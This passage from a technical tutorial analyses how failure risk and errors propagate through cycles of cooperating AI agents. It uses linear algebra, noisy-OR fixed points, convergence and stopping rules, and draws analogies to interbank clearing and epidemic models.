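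The same pattern holds in any graph. Replacing r on the right-hand side of the additive rule with b + Wr, and doing so repeatedly, gives:

r = b + Wr = b + Wb + W²r = b + Wb + W²b + W³r = …

If the last term shrinks to nothing, what remains is a sum over paths:

r = b + Wb + W²b + W³b + …

Each power Wᵏ accounts for the paths with k edges. For example, the planner-to-coder entry of W³ is 0.15, the product of the weights along the path planner → coder → reviewer → coder. A path can revisit components, so a cycle creates paths of unlimited length. In an acyclic graph with n components, no path has more than n − 1 edges, so the sum has finitely many nonzero terms.

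The infinite sum has a short form. Let S = I + W + W² + …, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying S by W and adding I gives S again, so (I − W)S = I, and S is the inverse of I − W:

r = (I − W)⁻¹ b

Stachurski and Sargent (2022), in *Economic Networks*, a textbook, present this result as the Neumann series lemma.

The inverse also shows where the risk comes from. In the example, its row for the reviewer is:

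reviewer = 0.43 × planner's own risk + 0.86 × coder's own risk + 1.43 × reviewer's own risk

The three parts are $4.29, $17.14 and $7.14. Cutting the coder's own risk by one dollar lowers the reviewer's total by 86 cents, compared with 60 cents without the loop. The factor of 1.43 is 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …, because the reviewer's own mistakes also come back to it through the coder.

### The condition for a finite answer

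The sum is finite if the additions die out as the paths get longer, and the spectral radius of W determines whether they do. An eigenvalue of W is a factor by which multiplication by W scales some set of figures without changing their proportions. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, and in the long run the additions grow or shrink by this factor each round. In the example, it is about 0.55, the square root of the loop gain. The additions in the table shrink unevenly from one round to the next, but over any two rounds they shrink by a factor of exactly 0.3.

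If the spectral radius is below 1, there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated updating approaches it from any starting figures. Each round multiplies the difference between two runs with different starts by W, so the difference shrinks toward zero. An analyst who started with a million dollars for every component would still end up at 39.29 for the coder.

For a single cycle of n edges, the spectral radius is the nth root of the loop gain, so it is below 1 whenever the loop gain is. If cycles overlap, the spectral radius can exceed 1 even when every loop gain is below 1. Suppose three agents each read the other two, and every edge has a weight of 0.6. A loop between two agents has a gain of 0.36 and a loop through all three has a gain of 0.216, both below 1. But each agent receives 60% of the risk of each of the other two, so additions that are equal across the agents grow by a factor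 of 1.2 per round, and their sum is infinite.

Row and column sums provide a quick check that needs no eigenvalues. Stachurski and Sargent show that the spectral radius of a matrix without negative entries lies between its smallest and largest row sums, and likewise for its column sums. Here a row sum is the total weight on the edges into a component, and a column sum is the total weight on the edges out of it. If all the row sums or all the column sums are below 1, the answer is finite. For the three agents, every row sum is 1.2, so the spectral radius is also 1.2.

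The row sums are inconclusive for the coding assistant, because the edges into the coder have a total weight of exactly 1 (0.5 from the planner and 0.5 from the reviewer). The column sums are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, all below 1, which is enough to show that repeated updating settles on one answer. The analyst could also check the row sums for the coder and reviewer alone, because the planner's edge is not on any cycle and does not affect the spectral radius.

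Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, apply the same series to prediction errors. Their agents predict how an action in one module of a system will affect the others. Each module's predictions are slightly wrong, and a matrix B describes how the errors carry over from module to module. If the spectral radius of B is below 1, the accumulated error converges to (I − B)⁻¹ times the local errors. If B has an eigenvalue that equals 1 or has an absolute value above 1, and the local errors have a component in the corresponding direction, the expected squared error grows without limit.

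Their proof of unlimited growth assumes that B is normal, meaning that it commutes with its own transpose. Their simple formula for the largest possible error makes the same assumption:

expected squared error ≤ ε / min |1 − λ|²

Here ε bounds the expected squared local error, and λ runs over the eigenvalues of B. Dependency graphs rarely meet the assumption, and an acyclic graph with at least one edge never does. For example, if a planner passes errors to a coder with a weight of 5, the coder receives five times the planner's error, but all eigenvalues are zero, so the formula would give no amplification.

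For risk, the unlimited growth doesn't depend on this assumption, because the weights are never negative. The Perron–Frobenius theorem then gives each component a non-negative factor such that, if each component's addition is multiplied by its factor, the sum of the results is multiplied by exactly the spectral radius every round. If the spectral radius is at least 1 and some component with a positive factor has risk of its own, this sum starts positive and never shrinks.

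Song and Cai also offer an experiment in support of their theorem. In a synthetic system, they compared a model that had learned from observed sequences with one that knew the true causal graph, and varied the depth of the graph. The gap in mean squared error was 3.39 at depth 1 and 4.24 at depth 8, but only 3.31 at depth 6. Over the six depths they tried, the rank correlation between depth and gap is 0.54, and about one in seven random orderings would give a correlation at least that high. The experiment varies depth, not the spectral radius, so it doesn't test whether anything changes at a radius of 1.

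### A loop gain above 1

Now suppose wrong review comments are expensive because the coder responds to them by rewriting working code. Each dollar of the reviewer's risk causes 1.80 dollars of harm in the code, so the weight is 1.8 and the loop gain is 1.08. Every trip around the loop then adds 8% more than the one before. The coder's risk figure is 94 dollars after four rounds and about 20,400 dollars after a hundred.

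Solving the equations directly gives −425 dollars for the coder and −250 for the reviewer, and a program that inverts I − W returns these numbers without an error message. In a strongly connected group with own risk and a spectral radius above 1, at least one figure is always negative, so checking for negative figures detects this failure. If the spectral radius is exactly 1, the inverse does not exist.

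When the loop gain is slightly below 1, the answer is finite but hard to trust. Raising the reviewer-to-coder weight from 1.5 to 1.6 raises the loop gain from 0.9 to 0.96 and the coder's risk from 325 dollars to 825 dollars. Few teams could measure the weight accurately enough to tell 1.5 from 1.6.

No company can lose an infinite amount. If the code and accounts within the assistant's reach are worth 10,000 dollars, expected harm cannot exceed 10,000 dollars. A loop gain above 1 therefore means that the additive rule's assumption of fixed proportions has to break down somewhere before that point. The simplest repair is a cap cᵢ on each component's figure:

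rᵢ = min(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ, cᵢ)

Stachurski and Sargent use a rule of this form for factories with limited capacity. They show that it has at least one fixed point whatever the spectral radius, and exactly one if every own term and every cap is positive.

With a cap of $10,000 on each component, the coder's risk is $10,000 and the reviewer's is 5 + 0.6 × 10,000 = $6,005. Doubling the caps raises these figures to $20,000 and $12,005. Halving every component's own risk doesn't change the coder's figure and lowers the reviewer's by only $2.50. The result now depends almost entirely on how much there is to lose, and the quality of the components barely affects it.

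These figures are upper limits because the cap applies to the loss in each batch, and the average of capped losses cannot be higher than the capped average. If the assistant always stops after a few rounds of review, the unrolled calculation gives a finite figure without a cap and is the better choice.

### Why failure probabilities always settle

Under noisy-OR, each probability is 1 minus a product of numbers between 0 and 1, so it can never exceed 1. If the updates start from the components' own risks, the first update cannot lower any probability, because upstream faults can only add to a component's chance of failing. Later updates cannot lower any probability either, because raising an upstream probability never lowers a downstream one. Since the probabilities never fall and never exceed 1, they must converge, whatever the spectral radius.

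When the probabilities start at the components' own risks, repeated updating converges to the least fixed point, the fixed point with the lowest probability for every component. No fixed point can be below the components' own risks, so the run starts at or below all of them. It cannot rise above any of them, because updating lower probabilities never gives a higher result than updating the fixed point, and updating a fixed point leaves it unchanged. By the same reasoning, a run that starts with every probability at 1 falls to the greatest fixed point. Stachurski and Sargent prove both results for any rule in which higher inputs never give lower outputs, provided the rule has no sudden jumps. If both runs converge to the same values, there is only one fixed point.

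In the coding assistant, the components' own failure probabilities are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, and the reviewer-to-coder weight is 0.5. Both runs end at about 0.331 for the coder and 0.238 for the reviewer. The additive rule would give 0.393 and 0.286.

The two runs must meet if every component has some risk of its own. To see why in the case of a single unknown, consider a plot of the updated probability against the old one. The curve starts above the diagonal because the component's own risk remains even when the old probability is zero. It then bends downward because another upstream fault matters less when the component has probably failed already. Such a curve can cross the diagonal only once.

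For many components, let p be the least fixed point and q the greatest, and suppose that they differ. Let t be the smallest of the ratios pᵢ / qᵢ, which is then below 1. Consider what happens if all the probabilities in q shrink together to t times their size:

1. Because of the downward bend, updating tq gives at least tq + (1 − t)b. This is more than tq for every component, since all own risks are positive.
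2. By the choice of t, p is at least as large as tq everywhere. Updating p therefore gives at least as much as updating tq, which is more than tq for every component.
3. Updating p gives p again, so p is larger than tq for every component. But for the component with the smallest ratio, the two are equal.

The contradiction means p and q are the same. Stachurski and Sargent quote a more general theorem by Du for rules that bend downward in every direction. Noisy-OR does not qualify as it stands, because it bends upward when one upstream probability rises and another falls by the same amount. The argument here only needs the rule to bend downward when all the probabilities rise together. It also extends to graphs in which some components have no risk of their own, as long as each of these is downstream of a component that does.

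### Three agents that read one another

The argument fails if nothing in a cycle, or upstream of it, has any own risk. Suppose three agents each read the other two, every edge has a weight of 0.8, and none of the agents ever makes a mistake of its own. If all three have the same failure probability p, then:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.8p)² = 1.6p − 0.64p²

One solution is p = 0. Dividing by p gives the other, p = 0.6 / 0.64 = 0.9375.

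The starting value decides which answer the updates reach. From zero, the figures stay at zero. From 1, they fall to 0.96, 0.946 and 0.941, and settle at 0.9375. From 0.01, they rise to 0.016, 0.025 and 0.040, pass 0.5 in the tenth round and also settle at 0.9375. Even if only one of the three agents starts with a small positive value, all three reach 0.9375.

If these agents start with no errors, they will go wrong zero percent of the time, because they have no source for a first mistake. The higher figure, 0.9375, applies if a false claim is already circulating, for instance in notes from an earlier session, and the agents keep picking it up from one another. That figure may not be the true probability that an agent repeats the claim, because the rule treats the agents' failures as independent.

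Resetting one agent has no lasting effect in this model. If the team clears one agent's memory while the other two stay at 0.9375, the next update returns that agent to 0.9375. The other two drop to 0.75 for a round and then climb again. Only clearing all three at once brings the figures to zero and keeps them there.

The fixed point at zero also disappears if each agent has an own risk of 0.001, and the only fixed point is then about 0.938. An analyst who rounds 0.001 down to zero and starts updating from own risk would report zero risk instead of about 94%.

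With a smaller weight, the rounding would hardly matter. For a general weight w, the second solution is (2w − 1) / w², which is positive only if w is above 0.5. The spectral radius, 2w in this graph, passes 1 at the same point. At a weight of 0.4, an own risk of 0.001 leads to a failure probability of only about 0.005. The spectral radius therefore matters for noisy-OR too, because it determines whether tiny own risks can stay tiny, though not whether the figures settle.

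### Choosing between fixed points

Economists have studied the same problem in debts between banks. In *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, Eisenberg and Noe (2001) consider firms that owe one another money. A firm that cannot pay in full divides what it has among its creditors, but what it has depends on payments from its own debtors, who may be waiting for money from the same firm. A clearing vector is a list of payments consistent for all firms at once, so it is a fixed point. Eisenberg and Noe proved that one always exists, and that it is unique under mild conditions.

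In an example from Stachurski and Sargent, two banks owe each other one unit and have no other assets. Each can pay only if the other does, so both paying in full and neither paying anything are clearing vectors, just as 0 and 0.9375 are both fixed points for the three agents. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems: Properties of Equilibria* (Stachurski, 2022) shows that Eisenberg and Noe's extra conditions are unnecessary for a unique solution, except when no firm in the network has any cash. Cash has the same role here as own risk in noisy-OR, because without any, nothing determines which solution applies.

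When several solutions exist, most of this literature uses the greatest clearing vector, in which every bank pays at least as much as in any other solution. *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) argues that banks would always choose it because it leaves every institution with the greatest possible equity. Eisenberg and Noe's algorithm finds it by first assuming that no bank defaults and calculating the payments. It marks any bank that still cannot pay in full as in default, then recalculates and repeats until no new defaults appear.

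The same shortcut works for the capped additive rule. We start by assuming that the coder and reviewer are both at their caps of 10,000 dollars. The reviewer's equation then gives only 6,005 dollars, so the reviewer is below its cap. Using that value, the coder's equation gives 25 + 1.8 × 6,005 = 10,834 dollars, which is above the cap, so the coder stays at 10,000 dollars and the calculation is finished after one correction.

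Besting, Hoefer and Huth (2026), in *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks*, question the preference for the greatest clearing vector. It is desirable from a central point of view, but they doubt that any agency could dictate such payments across many countries in a crisis. If banks instead pay out the cash they have and pass on money as it comes in, payments rise toward the *least* clearing vector. In the two-bank example, neither bank ever makes the first payment.

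AI components pass on harm rather than money, so the least fixed point is the best outcome for the agents, whereas the least clearing vector is the worst outcome for the banks. Besting and colleagues' argument depends on how a process develops from its starting state, and it supports the least fixed point for agents that start in a clean state. The greatest fixed point is the more cautious choice, and evidence that a fault is already circulating also supports it. The operator of an AI system can usually also stop all the agents and restart them from a clean state, which no authority can do with banks in several countries.

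Own risk guarantees a single answer only under rules like noisy-OR. Rogers and Veraart (2013), in *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network*, added default costs to the model and found that it can then have many clearing vectors. Suppose two banks owe each other 10, each has 4 in cash, and a bank that defaults loses half of everything it has. If both pay in full, each has 14 and is solvent. If both pay only 4, each has 8, so it defaults, loses half and can pay only 4. Without default costs, paying in full would be the only solution. *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* (2026), a recent model of hidden losses at banks, selects the greatest clearing vector using Rogers and Veraart's algorithm for this case.

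Agents that look for agreement can produce the same effect. Suppose five agents each read the other four. Each makes its own mistake with a probability of 0.02, and each accepts a false claim with a probability of 0.95 if at least two of the others make it. If we treat the agents as independent, the update has three fixed points, at about 0.023, 0.225 and 0.951. Updates that start below 0.225 end at 0.023, and updates that start above it end at 0.951. Requiring two sources keeps isolated mistakes from spreading, but it gives no protection once a claim is common. An analyst who started only from each agent's own risk of 0.02 would miss the highest fixed point, so a rule like this justifies a second run that starts with every probability at 1.

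If a rule has sudden jumps, repeated updating can also approach a value that is not a fixed point. Besting and colleagues point out that, with default costs, updating from below may not reach the least clearing vector even in the limit. The same thing happens with a single component if its new figure is 0.25 plus half the old one when the old figure is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Starting from zero, the figures are 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on toward 0.5. A program that stops when the changes become small would report about 0.5, but the only fixed point is 1. Noisy-OR has no jumps, so this problem arises only if an analyst adds a cutoff, for example by treating every component with a failure probability of 50% or more as certain to fail.

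## How many rounds are enough, and how large is the remaining error?

Repeated updating only approaches the fixed point, so it needs a stopping rule. Most programs stop as soon as a round changes the figures by less than some threshold, which can be far too early. In the coding assistant with a reviewer-to-coder weight of 1.6, the loop gain is 0.96 and the coder's risk at the fixed point is 825 dollars. If the updates start from the components' own risks, round 127 is the first in which the coder's and the reviewer's figures both change by less than a dollar. The coder's figure is still about 60 dollars too low at that point, because hundreds of small additions remain.

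### From the last change to the error

Suppose that each round shrinks the difference between any two sets of figures by at least a factor c, which is below 1. If the last round changed the figures by d, the next will change them by at most cd, the one after that by at most c²d, and so on. The remaining error cannot exceed the sum of all these changes:

error ≤ cd + c²d + c³d + … = c / (1 − c) × d

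With c = 0.5, the error is at most as large as the last change. With c = 0.99, it can be 99 times as large, so a last change of 0.001 leaves an error of up to 0.099. To keep the error to at most ε, an analyst can stop once the last change is no more than ε(1 − c)/c. *Quantitative fixed-point theorems with verifiable hypotheses* (2026) derives a stopping rule of this kind.

If we measure each change as the total over all components, we can use the largest column sum from the previous section as c. With a reviewer-to-coder weight of 0.5, that sum is 0.6. Round 4 added 1.80 dollars to the coder's figure and 1.35 to the reviewer's, 3.15 in total, so the total error after that round is at most 1.5 × 3.15 = 4.73 dollars. The actual error is 3.86 dollars. The same c works for noisy-OR, which never passes on more of a change than the additive rule does with the same weights.

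We can also estimate the number of rounds in advance. The first round changed the figures by 19.50 dollars in total, so the error after k rounds is at most 0.6ᵏ × 19.50 / 0.4. This bound falls below one cent after 17 rounds, although the actual error does so after 14. Convergence takes longer as c gets closer to 1. Each further correct decimal place needs about 3 rounds at c = 0.5, 22 at 0.9 and 229 at 0.99.

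Estimating c from the observed figures can make the error bound too low. The coder's additions fell from 6.00 dollars in round 2 to 2.25 in round 3, a ratio of 0.375. Using this ratio as c would put the coder's error at no more than 1.35 dollars, but the actual error is 3.54. In the next round the ratio was back at 0.8. *T Extended Weakly Contractive, Kannan, and Geraghty Mappings Fixed Points, Equivalences* (2026) shows that a bound based on an observed ratio is valid only if no later ratio exceeds it, so the analyst would have to keep checking the ratio in later rounds.

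Small errors in the updates matter more when c is close to 1, as *Termination criteria for inexact fixed point methods* (2013) points out. An error of up to ε in every round can shift the final figures by up to ε/(1 − c). With c = 0.99, rounding to three decimal places in each round can leave the result off by up to 0.05.

### Approaching the answer from both sides

An analyst can do without c by running the updates from below and from above at the same time. Under noisy-OR, the fixed point always lies between the two runs from the previous section, one starting from the components' own risks and the other with every component in the cycle at 1, so the gap limits the error. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, call this interval iteration. For the coding assistant's failure probabilities, again with a reviewer-to-coder weight of 0.5, it gives:

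| Round | Coder, from below | Coder, from above | Reviewer, from below | Reviewer, from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.259 | 0.620 | 0.164 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.476 | 0.198 | 0.403 |
| 4 | 0.324 | 0.362 | 0.230 | 0.274 |
| 6 | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.237 | 0.246 |

After six rounds, both gaps are below one percentage point. Reporting the midpoint halves the largest possible error.

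Haddad and Monmege developed the method for Markov decision processes, which model systems that move between states partly by chance and partly by choice. Their example is a chain of 21 states. The process starts in the middle, and each later step moves it one state further out or back to the middle, with equal probability. By symmetry, it finishes at the left end with a probability of 0.5.

PRISM, a widely used program for such calculations, stopped after 10 rounds with a threshold of 0.001 and reported a probability of about 0.00098. With a threshold on the relative change, it stopped after 780 rounds and reported 0.198. It gave no warning in either case. Interval iteration took 10,548 rounds and put the probability between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

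It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, note that the problem was first noticed in hand-made examples but has since appeared in benchmarks and real case studies. *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2022), however, describes the simple threshold as accurate in all available realistic case studies.

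Interval iteration needs a unique fixed point. The three agents with weights of 0.8 and no own risk have two, so the gap between the lower and upper bounds would never close, but at least this failure is visible. The method can also be slow. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports a small example that took roughly 300,000 rounds.

Expected harm has no natural maximum from which to start the upper run. Hartmanns and Kaminski therefore repeat the updates from below until they seem to settle, add a margin to every figure and update once more. If that last update raises no figure, the figures with the margin added are upper limits, because further updates can only lower them toward a fixed point.

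After round 4, the coder's figure was 37.55 dollars and the reviewer's was 26.45. Adding 2 dollars to each gives 39.55 and 28.45, but this guess fails because the next update raises the reviewer's figure to 28.73. Adding 3 dollars instead gives 40.55 and 29.45. This guess succeeds because the update lowers both figures, to 39.73 and 29.33, so the coder's risk must be between 37.55 and 39.73 dollars. If every component has some risk of its own, a successful guess also proves that the spectral radius is below 1.

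Hartmanns and Kaminski tested this on 94 benchmark problems. It usually added less than 50% to the running time, and it was correct on every problem that had a reference result, while plain iteration was sometimes wrong. The guessing could in principle go on forever, although it never did in their tests.

### Three agents at the threshold

The bound on the error is useless when c = 1. Suppose that three agents each read the other two, every edge has a weight of 0.5, none of the agents has any own risk, and all three currently repeat a false claim. They share the same failure probability x, which noisy-OR updates as follows:

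x → 1 − (1 − x/2)² = x − x²/4

The only fixed point is 0, but x approaches it more and more slowly because each decrease is proportional to the square of x. Each round adds slightly more than 1/4 to 1/x, so after k rounds x is about 4/k. The value of x is 0.037 after 100 rounds and 0.004 after 1,000. A program that stops when x changes by less than 0.001 in a round would stop after round 58 and report a probability of about 6%.

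The same pattern appears in branching processes in which each individual has one surviving offspring on average. The formula in *Critical Percolation and the Incipient Infinite Cluster on Galton-Watson Trees* (2018) gives the same 4/k for a tree in which every branch splits in two and each new branch survives with probability one half. In the example, the branches are the routes by which an agent could have picked up the claim. *Critical Galton-Watson branching processes with countably infinitely many types* (2020) recounts how Joffe and Spitzer extended the theory to several types of individual, so the agents don't need to be identical for this kind of slow decline.

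A small own risk speeds up convergence but changes the answer considerably. If each agent has an own risk of 0.001, the fixed point is about 0.061. Near it, the error shrinks by about 3% per round, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes about 72 rounds.

Newton's method is much faster than plain updating. Each round replaces the curve with its tangent at the current estimate and moves to the tangent's fixed point, which in this example halves x exactly. It takes ten rounds to bring x from 1 to below 0.001, compared with almost 4,000 for plain updating.

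Esparza, Kiefer and Luttenberger (2010), in *Computing the Least Fixed Point of Positive Polynomial Systems*, proved that within a strongly connected group, Newton's method eventually gains at least one binary digit of accuracy per round, even at the threshold. Their theorem covers polynomials with positive coefficients, and noisy-OR has this form if we write it for the probability that a component does not fail. Their method starts that probability at zero, so it finds the greatest fixed point for the failure probabilities. Each round of Newton's method takes on the order of n³ operations for n components, whereas an ordinary update takes about one multiplication per edge.

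### Simultaneous updates, single updates and direct solution

The tables so far show simultaneous updating, which calculates every component's new figure from the previous round's figures. Updating one component at a time lets each calculation use the figures already updated in the same round. With a reviewer-to-coder weight of 0.5, the additive rule first gives 27.50 dollars for the coder, then 5 + 0.6 × 27.50 = 21.50 dollars for the reviewer, instead of the 17 dollars from simultaneous updating. The reviewer's figure reaches 26.45 dollars after two such rounds, compared with four rounds of simultaneous updating.

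How much this helps depends on the order in which the components are updated. In a ring of ten components, one round carries risk all the way around if the updates follow the arrows, but moves most of it by only one edge if they run against the arrows.

A direct solver eliminates the unknowns one by one, as we did by substitution for the coder and reviewer. It needs no stopping rule and does not slow down as the loop gain approaches 1. It takes about n³/3 multiplications if every component depends on every other, and usually far fewer if most weights are zero. It only works for linear rules, so noisy-OR generally requires plain updating or Newton's method.

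Holzwarth's bachelor's thesis, *Exploring the Resolution of Delegations in Liquid Democracy with Fractional Delegation* (2025), compares three ways of solving equations of the same form. In the voting system it studies, people either vote or divide their vote among others, who may delegate it again. Each person's voting power is 1 plus the share they receive of each delegator's power, which is the additive rule with everyone's own risk set to 1. People who delegate pass on all their power, so it leaves a cycle only when it reaches someone who votes.

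Holzwarth tested a direct solver for sparse matrices, a linear programming solver and simultaneous updating. The table gives running times, or the rate at which they grew with the number of people n:

| Test | Direct solver | Linear programming | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large random graphs, up to 3 delegates each | n^3.07 | n^1.41 | n^1.20 |
| Dense graph, 2,000 people | 0.61 s | 76 s | 49 s |
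| Dense graph, 5,000 people | 8 s | 1,632 s | 306 s |
| Ring that loses 10% per trip | almost flat | almost flat | n^2.12 |

On the sparse random graphs, the direct solver took about 0.002 seconds for 1,000 people but became slower than the other two methods from around 12,000 people. On networks from real websites, iteration was fastest for the two with around 70,000 people or more, and the direct solver was fastest for one with 5,573.

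Iteration time also depended heavily on the details of the graph. A random graph with 12 people took 23 rounds and 0.2 milliseconds, while one with 13 people took 740 rounds and 4.3 milliseconds. In the larger graph, power could reach a voter only through an edge with a weight of 0.1, and the other 90% went back into the cycle.

The ring shows the same effect on a larger scale. Each trip around it takes n rounds and removes a tenth of the remaining power, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes about 22 trips, or 22n rounds. Each round updates n people, so the running time grew roughly with n². Updating people one at a time, in the order of the arrows, would complete each trip in a single round.

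The direct solver was about 38 times faster than iteration on the largest dense graph tested in the thesis. The thesis concludes that iteration scales better on dense graphs, based on the growth rates Holzwarth fitted (n^2.24 for iteration and n^2.89 for the direct solver). If both trends continued, iteration would catch up at more than a million people. The comparison leaves out the time for setting up the equations, and the iteration was written in Python while the solver was compiled. For a graph the size of Narayanan and Nagaraj's 17-agent bank, these differences would not matter, and a direct solver would be the simplest choice for the additive rule.

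### When more risk leads to more checking

Under the additive rule and noisy-OR, figures that start from the components' own risks can only rise. They can swing up and down if a higher estimate leads to a *lower* one in the next round, for example because the team responds to it with more checking. Suppose that the coder would cause 10 dollars of harm without checks, and that each dollar of estimated risk prompts enough checking to prevent 1.20 dollars of harm:

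x → 10 − 1.2x

The fixed point is 10 / 2.2 = 4.545 dollars. But if the program starts from 5 dollars, the next four estimates are 4, 5.20, 3.76 and 5.49, because each round reverses the sign of the error and makes it 20% larger. The estimate becomes negative in round 13. If the program replaces negative estimates with zero, the estimates eventually alternate between 0 and 10 dollars.

Relaxation averages each new estimate with the previous one. With equal weights, the update becomes:

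x → 0.5x + 0.5 × (10 − 1.2x) = 5 − 0.1x

Starting from 5, the estimates are now 4.50, 4.55 and 4.545. The fixed point is the same as before, because averaging a number with itself gives the same number. An attenuation factor does change the fixed point.

In this example, any weight below about 0.91 on the new estimate leads to the fixed point, and a weight of 1/2.2 reaches it in one step. Relaxation cannot make the additive rule converge when the loop gain is above 1, because the errors then grow without changing sign. It also slows down updates that were already converging steadily, and it makes the last change misleadingly small. With a weight of 0.01, each round covers only 1% of the distance to the new estimate, so a stopping rule should compare the current estimate with the full, unaveraged update.

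If the team adjusts its checking every week in response to the previous week's estimate, the actual risk swings as well as the calculated risk. The figure of 4.545 dollars then describes a team that adjusts more gradually. A team that alternates between weeks at 0 and 10 dollars has an average risk of 5 dollars.

### Relaxation in a medical network

Relaxation can also converge to a fixed point that is wrong. Loopy belief propagation estimates probabilities in a network of uncertain facts by having neighboring nodes exchange messages until the messages stop changing. It is exact in networks without loops. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, tested it on four networks with loops. On three, it converged after about 9 to 15 rounds on average and came close to the correct probabilities.

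The fourth network connects about 600 diseases to 4,000 symptoms and other findings by noisy-OR. Messages pass from diseases to findings and back from the observed findings to the diseases, so evidence for one disease can make another less likely. In all four test cases, the estimates for nearly all diseases swung between two very different values. Averaging the two values gave poor results, because the correct probability was rarely in the middle and sometimes not between them.

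Murphy and colleagues then gave the previous message a weight of 0.1 in each update. Three of the four cases now converged, usually within 10 to 15 rounds, but several of the resulting probabilities were far from correct. The fourth kept oscillating. On the networks where the method had already converged, this weighting made no difference to the results.

The swings seem related to how rare the diseases are. When the researchers replaced the diseases' prior probabilities, typically around one in a thousand, with random values between 0 and 1, all four cases converged without relaxation and the results were very accurate. They suggest using convergence to test whether the method suits a problem, since swings show up after only a few rounds. Relaxation weakens this test because in three cases it removed the swings but left some of the probabilities badly wrong.

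## Does a cycle count the same fault twice?

Even a fixed point calculated to many decimal places can be far from the actual failure probability. Suppose that two agents, A and B, work on the same task and read each other's answers. Each has a probability of 0.01 of making a mistake of its own, and each edge has a transmission weight of 0.9. Under noisy-OR, both agents have the same failure probability p:

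p = 1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.9p) = 0.01 + 0.891p

The only solution is p = 0.01 / 0.109 = 0.0917, and repeated updating converges to it. But the chance that at least one agent makes a mistake of its own is only 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. If each agent has one chance per task to go wrong, about 98% of tasks contain no mistake, so neither agent can be wrong in 9% of tasks.

### The echo

We can find the correct once-per-task figure directly. A is wrong if it makes its own mistake, or if B makes one and passes it on:

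1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0189

There is no third way. B can also catch A's mistake and pass it back, but by then A is already wrong.

Noisy-OR counts this third way anyway. If the updates start from the agents' own risks, the first update gives 0.0189 for both agents. The second update puts B's 0.0189 into A's formula, although 0.0089 of it is the chance that B made no mistake of its own but caught A's. Because noisy-OR treats B's state as independent of A's own mistakes, it includes impossible cases in which A made no mistake but got its own mistake back from B. These cases add 0.0079, which raises A's figure to 0.0268. Each later update adds 0.891 times as much as the one before. The additions from the second update onward make up 79% of the fixed point.

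Shrestha, Scarpino and Moore (2015), in *A message-passing approach for recurrent-state epidemic models on networks*, call this an echo chamber. In their example, one of two people starts out infected with probability δ, and nobody ever recovers. Each should end up infected with probability δ, but the usual equations treat the two as independent, so both probabilities rise to 1. Lokhov and Saad (2019), in *Scalable Influence Estimation Without Sampling*, find the same error in a method that repeats the noisy-OR update to estimate how far information spreads. Loopy belief propagation has a similar defect, which *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) describes as double-counting.

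The size of the error depends heavily on the weights:

| Weight on both edges | Correct once-per-task figure | Noisy-OR fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0110 | 0.0111 |
| 0.5 | 0.0150 | 0.0198 |
| 0.9 | 0.0189 | 0.0917 |
| 1 | 0.0199 | 1 |

Double counting hardly matters when the weights are 0.1, but when they are 1, noisy-OR gives a 100% chance of failure, even though 98% of tasks involve no mistake by either agent.

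### When the higher figure is right

Now suppose that both agents write a new answer every round, each using only the other's answer from the round before. Each new answer has a 1% chance of a fresh mistake and a 90% chance of picking up any mistake in the answer it builds on. In this case, 0.0917 is the correct long-run share of rounds in which A is wrong.

To see why, we can follow one chain of answers from A to B and back. While the answers are sound, a new mistake appears once every 100 rounds on average. The answer after a faulty one is also faulty with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.901, so a run of faulty answers lasts about 10 rounds. About 10 rounds in every 110 are therefore faulty.

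The loop no longer counts anything twice, because A's fresh mistakes in rounds 8 and 10 are separate events. Noisy-OR is still only approximate if an agent reads several others, because those agents may have picked up the same mistake. Each update also corresponds to one more round, so if the agents write their first answers independently, A's tenth answer is wrong with probability 0.063, the figure after nine updates. If the agents always stop after ten rounds, this is the right figure for A's final answer. The chance that either agent makes a fresh mistake at any point in those ten rounds is higher, at 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18.

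The analyst therefore has to decide what the loop means before choosing a method, mainly whether new mistakes can arise in every round. Giving each edge several attempts to pass on a mistake does not by itself produce the higher figure. If B's mistake has three chances to reach A during a task, the weight for the whole task is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, and A's failure probability rises only to 0.0199.

It also matters whether mistakes persist. Suppose A and B save everything in shared notes and never correct them. If each agent has a 1% chance of making a new mistake in each round, the notes have a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake after 50 rounds. Both the once-per-task figure and the fixed point are then far too low.

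Epidemiologists similarly distinguish one-way models, in which people never return to an earlier state, from recurrent models, in which they can recover and catch the disease again. Shrestha and colleagues block infections from going straight back to their source even in recurrent models, but concede that this is sometimes wrong. There is evidence that people catch gonorrhea and repeated ringworm infections back from someone they infected. An AI agent could likewise pick up a mistake again if it loses the mistake when its context is cleared and then reads it in another agent's answer.

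The input probabilities have to use the same unit as the calculation, whether per round or per task. Suppose a team finds that each agent, working alone, makes a mistake in 1% of ten-round tasks. Each agent's own risk per round is then about 0.001, and the long-run share of faulty rounds is about 0.01. Using the per-task rate of 0.01 in the per-round calculation would overstate that share about ninefold.

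The same question applies to expected harm. With a reviewer-to-coder weight of 0.5, the additive rule gave risks of 39.29 dollars for the coder and 28.57 for the reviewer. These figures are correct if a mistake causes new damage each time it goes around the cycle, for instance if the customer pays for another rewrite. If a returning mistake causes no new damage, only paths that visit each component at most once should count. The coder's risk is then 20 + 5 + 2.50 = 27.50 dollars, and the reviewer's is again 20 dollars.

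### Stopping before the echo

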